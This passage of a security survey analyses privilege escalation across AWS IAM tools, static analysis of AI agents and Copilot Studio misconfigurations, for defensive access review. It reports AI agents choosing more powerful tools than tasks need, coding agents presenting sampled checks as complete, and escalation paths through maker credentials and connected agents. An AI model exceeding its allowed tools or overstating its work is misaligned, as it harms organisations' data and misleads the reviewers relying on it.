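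TAC's developers suggest splitting the graph by account or department for very large organisations, but leave this to future work. Splitting the graph could hide paths that cross between its parts. In a SpecterOps demonstration, a path starts with a user in a development account, passes through the staging and production accounts, and ends with control of the account that manages the whole organisation. Each permission along the way looks reasonably restricted. Searching the accounts one at a time would miss the complete path.

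### Whether following chains explains the difference

The three older tools differ in how many policies and identities they analyze together, so comparing them helps show whether path analysis finds what narrower reviews miss. An article in Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* series described the differences in September 2021. Cloudsplaining examines one policy at a time, so it misses the combination when one policy lets a user start virtual machines and another lets the user assign roles to them. Pacu combines all the policies that apply to one identity but does not follow chains of access between identities. PMapper combines the policies and also follows the chains.

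Bishop Fox gives the example of two users, Alice and Bob, who may take on a role that can make itself an administrator. Pacu and Cloudsplaining would report the role but not Alice and Bob. PMapper would report all three.

On the synthetic tasks, PMapper found the most, followed by Pacu and then Cloudsplaining, as one would expect if breadth of view mattered. But the tools also recognise different kinds of escalation. TAC's developers count 21 patterns in Pacu and a similarly short list in Cloudsplaining, while TAC has 219 templates. Cloudsplaining's *Privilege Escalation Findings* credits the tool's escalation write-ups to research by Rhino Security Labs. PMapper, the only one of the three that follows chains, missed both real escalations, so following chains is not enough if the graph lacks the right links.

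The public tasks rarely require tracing chains of identities. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) included 32 escalations from IAM Vulnerable in its test. Prowler, a general security scanner that reports dangerous policies without tracing who can use them, caught 31. It missed only a chain of three roles, which PMapper found, but PMapper caught only 14 overall. The test's publisher maintains a competing tool, but that tool came second on these tasks, with 28.

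A long list of dangerous permissions can therefore almost match TAC's perfect score on the public tasks. To measure what chains contribute separately from the list, the developers could run TAC with all 219 templates but let permissions pass only once, then count any escalations it misses.

The reason PMapper does badly is also in some doubt. TAC's developers say it entirely misses escalation by running code or taking over credentials. In Bishop Fox's tests, PMapper detected a user who could replace the code of a function that had a powerful role, and another who could create access keys for somebody else's account. But it missed both cases in haitmg.pl's test, so the results may depend on the version or how the tester set up the task. PMapper is TAC's strongest competitor, but its last release was in January 2022.

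IAM Vulnerable is not independent of PMapper either. It began with 21 known escalation paths, and Art added 10 more, most after reading PMapper's source code, as he recounts in Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025). PMapper should therefore do better on this benchmark than on paths from other sources.

### Escalations that nobody has listed

All these tools depend on people having worked out which permissions are dangerous. In December 2025, Datadog Security Labs published a library of 65 known escalation paths on AWS. It found 27 of these paths (42%) that none of the free tools it evaluated could detect. In one of them, the user varies a well-known path by creating a set of resources across several accounts instead of in one.

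TAC's developers tried to avoid this problem by reviewing every AWS operation rather than collecting known attacks. Their tests used 206 of the 219 templates, so the extra coverage does serve a purpose. But the benchmark can't show that the templates are complete. A language model wrote the synthetic escalations from published material and people checked them, so an escalation that neither the model nor the checkers recognised could not become a task.

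Researchers keep finding new paths. Art (2026) identified more than a dozen with the help of AI and confirmed each by testing it. AWS also adds services, and somebody has to check whether their operations can pass on permissions. Agent platforms have the same problem, perhaps more severely, since a new kind of connection or trigger can create a kind of edge missing from all existing graphs.

### Why the benchmark can't measure false alarms

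All 533 tasks contain a real escalation, so a program that reported an escalation for every configuration without reading any would get a perfect score.

False alarms matter more when most cases are harmless. Suppose an organisation checks 10,000 pairings of a person with a sensitive permission, and 100 of them are real escalations. A program that finds all 100 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest produces 198 false alarms, so about two thirds of its reports are wrong. TAC's benchmark could not distinguish this program from one that makes no mistakes.

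The developers argue that they don't need to measure false alarms because TAC has "precision by construction". TAC reports an escalation only if it finds a specific sequence of permissions that leads to the target, where each step is a documented AWS operation whose requirements the configuration meets. This is a good reason to trust TAC more than a tool that flags any dangerous-looking permission. But this method guarantees only that the sequence works in TAC's model of AWS, and the model can be wrong in three ways.

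A template can leave out a requirement. According to Datadog Security Labs, the right to replace a function's code gives somebody administrator access only if a function exists and runs under a role with administrator permissions. Either whoever changed the code or an existing process must also run the function after the change. A template that omitted this last requirement would report an escalation even when nothing runs the changed function.

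The configuration can also be incomplete. An AWS organisation can set limits that apply to all its accounts, and a permission works only if the limits at every level above the account allow it. SpecterOps' free tool normally needs access to the management account to read these limits. Without that access, it still produces a graph, but the graph doesn't account for the limits and can contain paths that AWS would block.

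Even with complete data, a model can combine policies incorrectly, because the rules for combining them vary by service. For file storage within one account, permission from either the user's policy or the storage policy is enough. Across accounts, both must allow the request. Taking on a role always requires permission from both the user's policy and the role's policy. A model that applied the single-account storage rule to roles would find paths that don't exist. SpecterOps' tool accounts for these rules, but its makers still ask users to report any path they don't believe is real.

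TAC's developers also report perfect precision for the three older tools, but Bishop Fox's tests found false positives. Pacu and Cloudsplaining ignored restrictions on which policies a user could edit, so they reported an escalation even when the only editable policy applied to nobody. Cloudsplaining also raised false alarms when one policy allowed an action and another prohibited it. None of the three fully handled conditions, such as a permission that works only from certain network addresses. PMapper did apply organisation-wide limits, a feature described in NCC Group's *Tool Release Principal Mapper v1.1.0 Update*.

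IAM Vulnerable contains some configurations that look exploitable but are not, which Bishop Fox included to catch false alarms. TAC's 31 public tasks were all real escalations, so adding these harmless configurations would have been an easy first check.

A better benchmark would contain pairs of nearly identical configurations, one with an open path and one where a single setting blocks it. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) provides much of what such a benchmark needs. It offers more than 100 flawed configurations that users can set up in a test account, each with a script that confirms the escalation works by carrying it out. The same script should fail in the blocked version. Several configurations have paths through more than one identity. In one, a single role can read a storage bucket directly, but a user and two other roles can also reach it through a chain. A tool that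 names only the first role would miss the other three identities with access.

### Attacks that need no escalation

An earlier comparison with PMapper shows how much the count depends on what a tool looks for. *CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) describes AWS configurations as a list of relations, such as "this user may take on that role", and uses a planning program to search for attacks. The search starts from an intruder who controls one user and looks for the shortest sequence of actions that achieves a harmful result.

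The planner detected 19 of the 31 IAM Vulnerable escalations. The other 12 used services that Kazdagli and colleagues had left out to keep the planning problem small enough to solve. They also ran the planner on configurations from 14 commercial organisations, where it found 507 non-administrators whose accounts could be used for at least one attack, far more than PMapper flagged.

The comparison is uneven because PMapper looks only for privilege escalation, while the planner also looks for five other kinds of attack, including deleting data, stealing it and encrypting it for ransom. A user who already has the right to delete a company's files counts towards the 507 without any escalation. A fair comparison would count users only for privilege escalation, which both tools look for.

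Most of the attacks took only two or three actions, including the choice of which user the intruder controls. In one example, a per-identity review could find the problem, because the user had full control of a storage area with sensitive data and could delete it. Only sequences of four or more actions typically depended on roles or group memberships. The figure of 507 therefore greatly overstates how many people had authority that their own permissions would not reveal.

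Some of the findings were also harmless. In one organisation, many users could copy sensitive-looking data to a public location. Kazdagli and colleagues investigated and found that this path was real but harmless, because the data was artificial and the organisation had opened it to nearly everyone for software development.

The planner also has limits that TAC avoids. Kazdagli and colleagues proved that their version of the problem is NP-hard, and even after they split the configurations by account, the planner ran out of memory on some of them. They wanted a short, readable attack plan, and allowed each identity to take on only one role within a plan. TAC only computes which permissions an identity can accumulate, and its running time grows polynomially. Those permissions are the relevant result for computing effective authority, and a program can still work out an example path afterwards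 for any case someone wants to investigate.

### Working without the full configuration

TAC's main results assume that it can read an organisation's whole configuration. An organisation may not want to show all of it to an outside auditor, and even internal teams may see only part of it. Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) point out in *SkyEye* that tools which read AWS settings through one account at a time can miss paths that are visible only after combining what several accounts can read.

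In a second version of TAC, the customer names some of its identities, and the program asks whether a particular identity has a particular permission. The customer may refuse to answer. After each "yes", the program repeats the fixed-point calculation with the new fact. The developers trained a neural network on 2,000 synthetic tasks to choose the questions that would reveal an escalation soonest.

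This version found 43% of the escalations in the 500 test tasks with at most 10 questions and 73% with 100 questions, close to the 74% that Cloudsplaining found with full access. Asking at random found less than 7%. This version also found both real escalations within 60 questions. On IAM Vulnerable it found all 31 with 20 questions, but this is less impressive because each task had only 27 possible questions.

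In these tests, a program played the customer, and every answer it gave was correct. A real administrator could make mistakes or not know the answer. The method still seems useful for agents, because an auditor who cannot read an agent's credential setting could ask the agent's maker. Failing to find a path would be weak evidence that none exists, though, because the method misses more than a quarter of the escalations even after 100 questions.

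Another option is a coding agent, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer. An analyst can give it read-only access to AWS and ask it who can reach what. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg et al., 2026) compared two coding agents with a system that queries a prebuilt graph, using the same 28 questions about a company's live AWS accounts. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex on GPT-6 Astra, while the graph system used a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

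No complete list of correct answers existed, so Goldberg and colleagues pooled the factual claims that the three systems made. Language models weighted each claim by its importance for security and checked whether it was well founded. A system's score, called coverage, is the share of the total weight that belongs to claims it made correctly. If the pool held ten equally important claims and a system correctly made four, it would score 0.4.

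| Questions | Graph system | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| Access and reachability (5) | 0.474 | 0.300 | 0.274 |
| Blast radius (4) | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Exposure and access across accounts (4) | 0.638 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

Blast radius is how much an intruder could reach after taking over a given identity or resource, a measure close to effective authority. The graph system had its largest relative lead on blast radius.

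In this study, Sola Security tested its own product, the graph system. The agents had limited time or steps and no special security tools, and Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that such tools would have made them stronger competitors. The scores do not account for anything that all three systems missed. Even the winner earned only a little over half of the available credit, so its answers were far from a complete account of who could reach what.

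The coding agents sometimes checked only a sample of resources but answered as if they had checked them all, which would be a serious mistake in an access review. When asked which roles could read the company's storage buckets, Claude Code answered that no bucket policies existed. It had sampled 40 of about 5,000 buckets and mentioned this only in a note below the answer. 65 of the buckets had a policy that granted read access to everyone, although other settings may have blocked some of that access. Goldberg and colleagues saw both agents make this kind of mistake but did not measure how often.

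The graph system scored 0.81 when asked which identities would give an intruder the widest reach, compared with 0.34 for Claude Code and 0.40 for Codex. This question requires checking every identity, and the coding agents ran out of time or steps. The scores were nearly equal when the systems were asked what the single riskiest role could reach, at 0.45 for the graph system, 0.42 for Claude Code and 0.44 for Codex. A coding agent may therefore trace one person's authority about as well as a system with a prepared graph, while comparing thousands of people calls for a graph.

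The graph also has to contain the right links. For AI agents, the first link in every path is who can invoke the agent. When asked which Lambda functions could be invoked and by whom, Claude Code scored slightly higher than the graph system (0.42 against 0.39). Goldberg and colleagues explain that their graph had not indexed that relation in advance.

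## False positives and missed paths when agents are analysed statically

The AWS benchmarks contained no harmless configurations, so they could not show how often a path search raises a false alarm. There is some evidence for agents. The developers of one static analysis tool, which examines a program's code or settings without running it, checked 100 of its reports by hand and counted 27 as false. In 25 of those 27, the path itself was valid. Whether these 25 reports are mistakes depends on what "false positive" means, and people use the term for several different errors.

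### What people mean by a false positive

A graph can contain a false edge. For example, it may show that the help-desk agent still acts as the personnel officer after she has switched it to on-behalf-of access. An administrator can find out whether the edge is real by reading the agent's credential setting. If he can't read it, he can send the agent a harmless request that uses the same tool and look in the database server's log for the account that signed in.

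A path can also fail even though every edge in it exists. Suppose the help-desk agent can call a reporting agent, which can query payroll. If the help-desk agent's code passes on only a ticket number and the query needs an employee's name, the clerk's question never reaches payroll. To find this out, someone has to test the whole path in a copy of the system or study the code that connects the steps.

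*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), which deals with ordinary software, reports that studying a small part of the code is often enough to check a warning. Its tool examined 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. A language model prepared the relevant piece of code, and a precise analysis then decided whether the error could occur. Depending on the model, this dismissed between 78 and 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs. Every model tested dismissed real bugs when it made the final decision itself. For agents, too, it would be safer to use a model to gather evidence about a suspicious path than to let it decide whether to dismiss the path.

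Finally, access can be real but intended, as when the help-desk agent resets a clerk's forgotten password. Tests and logs show only that access works, so someone responsible for the data must decide whether the access is acceptable. The agent maker's opinion is not enough, since she may have wanted everyone to use it without realising that it would answer questions about pay.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define escalation as any action beyond the minimum that a user's request requires. They acknowledge that this minimum is often unknown in advance. Taken literally, their definition would also permit the clerk's question about his manager's salary, because answering it requires reading the salary. An organisation therefore needs a rule about who may have the data as well as a way to judge what each request needs.

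### How AgentFlow reads an agent's source code

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built the tool described in *AGENTFLOW* and checked its reports by hand. The tool analyses agents written in Python with a framework, a library of ready-made parts for building agents. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand a task to an operations agent, which can send email once somebody approves. The two agents share a memory of the conversation. No ordinary function call connects them, so standard analysis tools would miss the link.

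AgentFlow recovers such links in four steps:

1. It looks for the framework's own constructs, such as the line that declares an agent and lists its tools. It has rules for 143 constructs in five frameworks.
2. It traces each name back to its definition. The operations agent's tool list contains only the name of the email tool, and the definition elsewhere in the code shows that the tool requires approval.
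3. It draws edges from each agent to the tools it may call. If a call requires approval, the edge passes through a node for the approval rule.
4. It connects the agents. A declared handoff becomes an edge from one agent to the other. If one agent writes to a shared memory and another reads from it, information can flow from the first to the second through a node for the memory.

The code shows that the research agent can hand over a task, but whether it does depends on the model's output at run time. AgentFlow therefore over-approximates by including every transfer the program permits.

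Static analysis helps to find two parts of the formula for effective authority: the actions an agent's tools can perform, T(a), and the links between agents. It does not show who may invoke the agent or which identity it runs as. For example, a database tool may read its password from a setting that an administrator fills in during installation, so one company could give the program an account that reads office numbers, and another could give the same program an account that reads payroll. The code also shows that an email needs approval, but not who can approve it.

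An analyst would have to combine AgentFlow's graph with the sharing lists and accounts of the installed agent. Some other tools do part of this. Agent Audit, for example, also reads configuration files and looks for credentials, according to a short survey in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). AgentFlow does not cover low-code agents, which include many of the agents that ordinary employees build.

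### What AgentFlow found in 5,399 programs

Wang and colleagues used AgentFlow to search 5,399 agent projects from GitHub for what they call prompt-to-tool risks. AgentFlow reports a risk if text in an agent's prompt can influence what the agent passes to a sensitive tool. It reported 4,357 risks in 238 projects (4.4% of those searched). The tool could send data outside in 129 of these projects, access files in 74, query a database in 42, and run commands or code in 41. Some projects had more than one type of risk.

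AgentFlow's reports show where escalation would be possible if the wrong person could invoke the agent. These numbers don't count escalations in the sense of effective authority, because AgentFlow has no information about the permissions of the person who writes the prompt, and that person may have every right to use the tool directly.

The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per project. The median graph had 208 nodes and 206 edges, about as many edges as a tree would have, which is encouraging for methods of choosing removals that need a tree-like graph. But the largest graph had 3,370 nodes and 17,678 edges. Each graph also covers only one program, including its prompts and models, so a company's graph of people, agents and identities could have a very different shape.

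Wang and colleagues read the source code behind 100 of the reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path was valid but AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the tool at the end. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven ran read-only database queries, and five were calculators that could not run arbitrary code.

Many of these 25 reports could be correct when the aim is to compute effective authority. The clerk's question about his manager's salary, for example, is a database query that changes nothing. If the 20 tools that read files or databases let somebody see data they otherwise couldn't, an access review should include them. At most two of the 100 reports had a faulty path. The audit therefore suggests that AgentFlow recovers links well but is weaker at identifying which of them matter.

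The 100 reports are less informative than reports from 100 separate projects would be, because AgentFlow produced an average of 18 reports per affected project and one misjudged tool can cause many of them. The audit was also done by reading code, without running the agents, so it could not show how often a model would take the steps.

To look for missed risks, Wang and colleagues examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but appeared in no report. Nine had a risk that AgentFlow should have found. The main causes of these misses were commands that developers had wrapped in their own functions, tools that the program chose at runtime, and custom methods of coordinating agents.

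The 9% is a share of the unreported agents with privileged tools, not of all risks, so the number of risks AgentFlow misses depends on how many such agents the programs contain. If there were 1,000, it would miss about 90 risks, and if there were 20,000, about 1,800. The sample also excludes the hardest cases, agents written entirely from scratch, because Wang and colleagues collected only projects in which they recognised a framework's constructs.

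### How many suspected cases proved real on Android

Android phones had a similar problem long before AI agents. Each app has its own permissions, such as the right to use the phone's location, but an app without a permission may get an app that has it to act on its behalf. In 2011, *Permission Re-Delegation*, by Felt, Wang and colleagues, looked for this kind of confused deputy in 872 apps.

A rough first check flagged any app that had both a sensitive permission and an unprotected interface through which other apps could call it. It flagged 320 apps, or 37%. The equivalent for agents would be to list every agent that many people can invoke and that runs as a powerful identity, without checking whether its tools let those people use that identity's privileges.

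Felt and colleagues then looked more closely at the 16 apps that came with the phone, 11 of which were suspect. A program searched their code for paths from the open interface to a protected operation, and the researchers built a test for each path it found. They got 15 attacks to work across five apps. For instance, the Settings app would switch wireless networking or location tracking on or off for any app that sent a request.

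At least five of the 11 suspects (45%) were vulnerable. The true share may well be higher, because the search could not follow some common programming patterns and the tests covered only operations with a visible effect. Felt and colleagues thought the other six were probably vulnerable too. They did not test the remaining 309 suspects this way, and apps from outside developers might have a different rate.

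The Android study suggests that a simple check of two facts can be worth following up, even though it ignores the path between them. It also shows the value of carrying out the suspected action, since a working attack is hard to dispute. But Felt and colleagues could expect an app to respond the same way each time they sent it the same message, whereas an agent might refuse a request once and carry it out the next time.

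### When a step depends on a model

Static analysis normally works out what a function does with its input by reading the function's code, but a call to a language model has no such code. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 8,119 cases from real software in which a program inserts text into a prompt. The inserted text left some trace in the model's output in 93% of cases and none in the other 7%.

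Xu and colleagues then asked reviewers whether an attacker who controlled a piece of text could use it to influence a dangerous operation later in the program, such as running a command. The reviewers judged this possible for 110 of 353 pairs of a text and an operation. An analysis that assumes everything passes through the model would find all 110, but only 31% of its reports would be correct. Xu and colleagues' method discards text that appears to leave no trace, then uses a language model to follow the program's code from there. With the best of four models, it found 94% of the real cases, and 73% of its reports were correct. Most of the gain probably came from following the code, because few inputs left no trace.

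Discarding text that seems to have no effect can also make the analysis miss real paths. In four of 30 pairs where the model appeared to ignore the text, the reviewers found that an attacker could still reach the operation.

#### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which ones models choose. Each of their 544 simulated tasks could be completed with any of six tools, three narrow and three more powerful. In one task, the agent could enrol a student in a course through the normal registration system or by forcing an entry as an administrator. The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error, and a second call would have succeeded.

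Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks. Failures of the narrow tools had a large effect on this choice. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, but in 13 tasks it did so after one narrow tool failed, and in 35 after two failed.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with eight models (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). They also counted how often a model used a powerful tool after each narrow one had failed once. The table compares results for the seven models common to both studies.

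| Model | Original study: before trying all narrow tools | Repeat study: before trying all narrow tools | Repeat study: at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

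When there were no failures, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of tasks. When failures occurred, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the problem, so it completed only a fifth of the tasks. Llama-3.1-8B instead often called tools that did not exist.

Ordinary requests can have a similar effect. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a list of tools and a document describing a job and its limits, and asked which tools they would use. The models failed on 45% to 67% of requests, mostly by choosing tools beyond those the job required. When a broader tool was more convenient because it needed less information from the user, every model failed on at least 75% of requests. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice, so something outside the model has to enforce them.

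The analysis of effective authority should therefore include every tool an agent has, even if the agent would normally use a narrower one. Suppose the help-desk agent can look up one employee's office or search the whole personnel database. On most days it may use the narrow tool, but during an outage it may search the database and return more than the clerk asked for. Removing the broad tool is more reliable than expecting the model to avoid it. In a small experiment reported in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, a GPT-5.1 agent ran system commands in four of ten attempts at a task that needed only file tools. Limiting it to an approved list of tools stopped this, and successful attempts fell from seven to six.

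### What to do about a likely refusal

A model may refuse to tell the clerk his manager's salary. An analyst could then remove the edge, lower its weight or ignore the refusal.

The case for removing the edge is that an attack that no longer works matters less, and a security team with thousands of findings might reasonably start with attacks that succeed. Xu and colleagues treat a refusal as a block, so text that only produces refusals has no path to later operations. They also tried to reproduce past vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, with two current models. Only six still worked, and they attribute the failure of the others to the models' safety training.

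But a refusal depends on the model and the wording, and the maker can switch to another model without changing anybody's permissions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also doesn't necessarily make it careful with authority. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra safety training. Its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model without information about who may see salaries could treat the clerk's question as harmless.

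Giving the edge a lower weight keeps it in the graph but moves it down the list. This fits the evidence that some models are much more careful than others and that instructions can help. When Parkinson and colleagues told Qwen3.5-397B to use the least powerful tool and showed it how powerful each one was, premature use of powerful tools fell from 38.4% to 2.9%. Over the whole task, it still used one 39.3% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports another run of the same benchmark, in which an instruction reduced the rate only from 45.2% to 41.2%, or to 37.9% in a model with additional training.

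The right weight is hard to determine. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in one study and 12.9% in the other, on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose excessive tools in 1.5% of Parkinson and colleagues' tasks and in 56% of those in FORTIS, which used a stricter definition and a different kind of task. A weight measured in a simulation last month may be a poor guide to how a company's own agent behaves.

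The third option is to ignore the refusal. The database server will return the salary whenever the agent runs the query, so only the model's refusal prevents the clerk from seeing it. If the model complies with one in 20 attempts on average and each attempt is independent, a clerk who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of getting an answer. The drawback is that the list grows to include requests a model would almost always refuse.

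Ignoring the model's refusals is still the best choice for computing effective authority, and the weights can help a reviewer decide where to start. However, the analyst should leave an action out of T(a) if software outside the model blocks it. For example, if the tool's own code rejects every query about salaries, the agent cannot perform that action.

### How uncertain edges add up

Suppose each edge in a graph has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. A path with five edges works only if all five are right, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59%. If a clerk has three such paths to payroll with no edge in common, the probability that at least one works is

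1 − (1 − 0.9^5)³ ≈ 93%.

The analyst can then be fairly confident that the clerk can reach payroll while being unsure about each path. If a test rules out one of the three paths, the probability that the clerk can reach payroll falls only to 83%. Dismissing one reported path as a false positive therefore doesn't show that the person at its start lacks access.

Real edges are often not independent. If the three paths begin with the same edge and share no others, the probability that at least one works falls from 93% to 86%, because an error in that edge breaks all three. Edges can also be wrong for the same reason. Suppose every edge in the graph comes from the credential setting on one platform, and the collector has a 90% chance of reading that setting correctly. The edges are then either all right or all wrong, so each path has a 90% chance of working instead of 59%, and the chance that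 at least one of the three works is also 90%.

When many results depend on the same edge, an analyst can check them all at once by checking that edge. If the results for 1,000 people depend on one edge with a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of false positives is 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

Li and colleagues use the same multiplication to estimate how often a model would choose the right job description and then stay within it. For Claude Opus 4.7 the rates were 54.8% and 26.1%, which gives 14.3%. They note that this assumes the two stages are independent, and call it an optimistic upper bound because it ignores mistakes that carry over from one stage to the next. But if clear requests tend to succeed at both stages, the combined rate could be as high as 26.1%.

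The graph should record the probability that a connection exists separately from the probability that the model complies with a request. Repeated attempts may overcome a refusal but not a missing connection, and a single weight for the edge would hide this difference. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent is connected to payroll, and a connected agent answers the clerk's question once in 20 attempts. The clerk has a 4.5% chance of success if he asks once and about 83% if he asks 50 times, but his chance can never exceed 90% however often he asks.

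### Why real paths go missing

Some settings that determine whether an edge exists are not exposed through any interface a collector can read. BloodHound omits such an edge, while Parisel's rule would include it. Similarly, when a program chooses its tools while running, its source code may not list them all. The analyst can ask the maker or observe the agent in a test, but first has to know that information is missing.

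Agents can also be missing from the inventory, since an employee may run one on a laptop or build it on a platform that nobody scans. Even when an analyst has the code, different tools find different numbers of agents in it. On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow found 738 agents, while two older tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, found 284 and 149. Agentic Radar could not process 29 of the projects. A company that relied on one of the older tools could have a graph that looks complete but omits most of its agents.

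Shared memory can connect agents that never call each other. AgentFlow can find such a link when both agents use the same memory within one program. If one program writes notes to a shared folder and another program's agent reads them, analysing the two programs separately would miss the connection. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* gives an example of an effect that outlasts the agent's run, in which an agent changes a configuration file and so affects later deployments of a company's software. To find these paths, an analysis must include links through shared resources, as Parisel's graph does.

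Data also goes out of date. Wang and colleagues analysed the latest version of each project on GitHub, but a company may still be running an older one. A maker can change an agent's credentials the day after a collector has read them. Frameworks also change quickly, and AgentFlow needs new rules for recognising agents when they do.

Logs of agents' actions can reveal some of these gaps. If a log shows one agent calling another and the graph has no edge between them, the graph is incomplete or out of date. But an edge that never appears in the logs may still be real. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026), which compares static analysis with records of running programs, points out that such records contain only the links that some run used. If an agent reads payroll once a year to prepare tax forms, a log from June would not show it. An analyst can therefore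 use logs to add edges to the graph, but needs other evidence before deleting one.

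## Escalation through agents in deployed systems, and what access reviews would have shown

Static analysis can show that an agent's code permits a path to sensitive data, but not that any organisation has set up the agent in a way that opens it. Security researchers have documented several cases in products that companies use. Most of these cases are the researchers' own demonstrations rather than real intrusions, and most of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such problems.

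### Agents that run on their maker's credentials

Microsoft's security researchers describe ten agent misconfigurations they find in real organisations. They begin with a help-desk agent much like the one in the payroll case. Someone on the support team connects it to an internal database so it can look up customer information, and doesn't require users to sign in because the agent is "only" for internal use. According to Microsoft, this agent has more than half of the ten problems, and security teams rarely get an alert when somebody creates one like it. Microsoft doesn't say how many such agents exist.

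If the database tool uses maker credentials, anyone with the link can query the database through the maker's account, within the limits of the tool. A review of the maker's account would show database access that she needs for her job. Anonymous callers have no accounts, so no per-identity review would list them. Reviewers would see the path only if they combined three facts: the agent requires no sign-in, its tool uses the maker's connection, and the maker can read the database.

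BloodHound's extension for Microsoft's agents has most of the necessary edges, if the collected data confirm the credential setting. It is less clear whether the graph has a node for anonymous callers. Without one, a search could find that each employee can reach the database, but not that anonymous callers can.

An organisation can find the risky setting without a graph. Microsoft publishes searches that list agents without sign-in and agents with maker credentials. Maester, a tool that tests Microsoft cloud settings, flags Copilot Studio agents whose connector tools use the maker's credentials. Either check would catch the help-desk agent. But both look at agents one at a time, and an agent that reports the weather gets the same warning as one that reads payroll. If a company has 300 flagged agents, somebody still has to work out what each maker's account can reach through the agent's tools.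 A graph can do that for all of them at once.

Three other problems on Microsoft's list affect what a graph should contain:

- An agent may keep running after its owner leaves the company. A reviewer could close the former employee's entry without learning that the agent exists.
- Makers sometimes paste passwords or access keys into an agent's definition. Anyone who can read the definition can then use them, so permission to read it needs an edge to the system that the password opens.
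- Some agents send requests directly to a web address instead of using one of Microsoft's prebuilt connectors. A graph that relies on connection records would miss the system at the other end.

### Which credentials Copilot Studio selects by default

Microsoft and BeyondTrust disagree about how easily a maker can end up with the risky setting, in which a tool uses the maker's credentials. Microsoft says that tools use the end user's credentials by default and that a maker who switches to her own gets a warning. BeyondTrust says that Copilot Studio "often" selects maker credentials when someone sets up a tool.

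Sources differ on whether tools use the user's or the maker's credentials by default. Microsoft's documentation says that a connector tool added inside a topic (a structured conversation flow) uses the user's credentials by default. Duffy, who wanted his colleagues to get ServiceNow data through his own account, had to change the setting by hand in January 2026. But the Microsoft article that describes end-user credentials as the default also says that makers may use their own for convenience because this is "the default setting of certain tools". The default seems to depend on the tool and how the maker adds it, and it may have changed over time.

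By default, Copilot Studio also lets makers choose either kind of credential, but that setting doesn't determine which kind Copilot Studio selects first.

Even where end-user credentials are the default, makers can have a practical reason to change that setting. Microsoft lists several places where an agent's tools cannot prompt users to sign in, including mobile apps and the demonstration website that comes with Copilot Studio. A maker who wants a tool to work there may find it easiest to use her own credentials. An analyst should therefore check each tool's setting instead of assuming the default.

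Microsoft added controls in 2026. A notice reposted by itelio announced a check that stops makers from sharing agents and flows that rely on unsafe identities, such as maker credentials not intended for reuse. It was due to enter public preview on 24 July. Administrators can also forbid maker credentials altogether in an environment, which is a container for a set of a company's agents and their data. Microsoft says that every tool of every agent there then immediately switches to end-user credentials. This would remove all the paths through maker credentials in that environment, including any not yet found.

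### Agents that other agents can borrow

Copilot Studio's Connected Agents feature, which Microsoft announced in 2025, lets one agent use another's tools and knowledge so that makers don't have to build the same thing twice. According to Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents*, the feature is on by default for new agents and makes them available to all other agents in the same environment.

Zenity Labs built a customer-support agent that sends email from a company's official support address. The email tool runs on the maker's credentials because replies should come from the support mailbox, not the user's. A second person with access to the environment could connect their own agent and send email from the official address. If that person opened the new agent to anonymous users, anyone on the internet could send email from that address.

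A reviewer who checked each identity separately would find little to object to. The second person is allowed to build agents, as many employees are. Their agent has no mailbox of its own. The support agent needs the official mailbox to answer customers. Combining these facts shows a path from the person through both agents to the mailbox.

As with roles on AWS, someone may have the right to link the two agents after the review and use the link the same day, so the graph needs an edge for that right as well as edges for existing links. A single node for the environment can represent all the possible links.

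Zenity Labs is not entirely clear about who can make such a connection. It says that all other agents in the environment can use a connectable agent, but also that a maker who gives someone editor rights enables that person to connect an agent. If only editors can connect agents, the feature would add little to anyone's effective authority, because an editor could already change the support agent. If anyone who builds agents in the environment can connect them, people who had no access to the mailbox would gain it. An analyst would have to test who can connect agents before drawing the edges.

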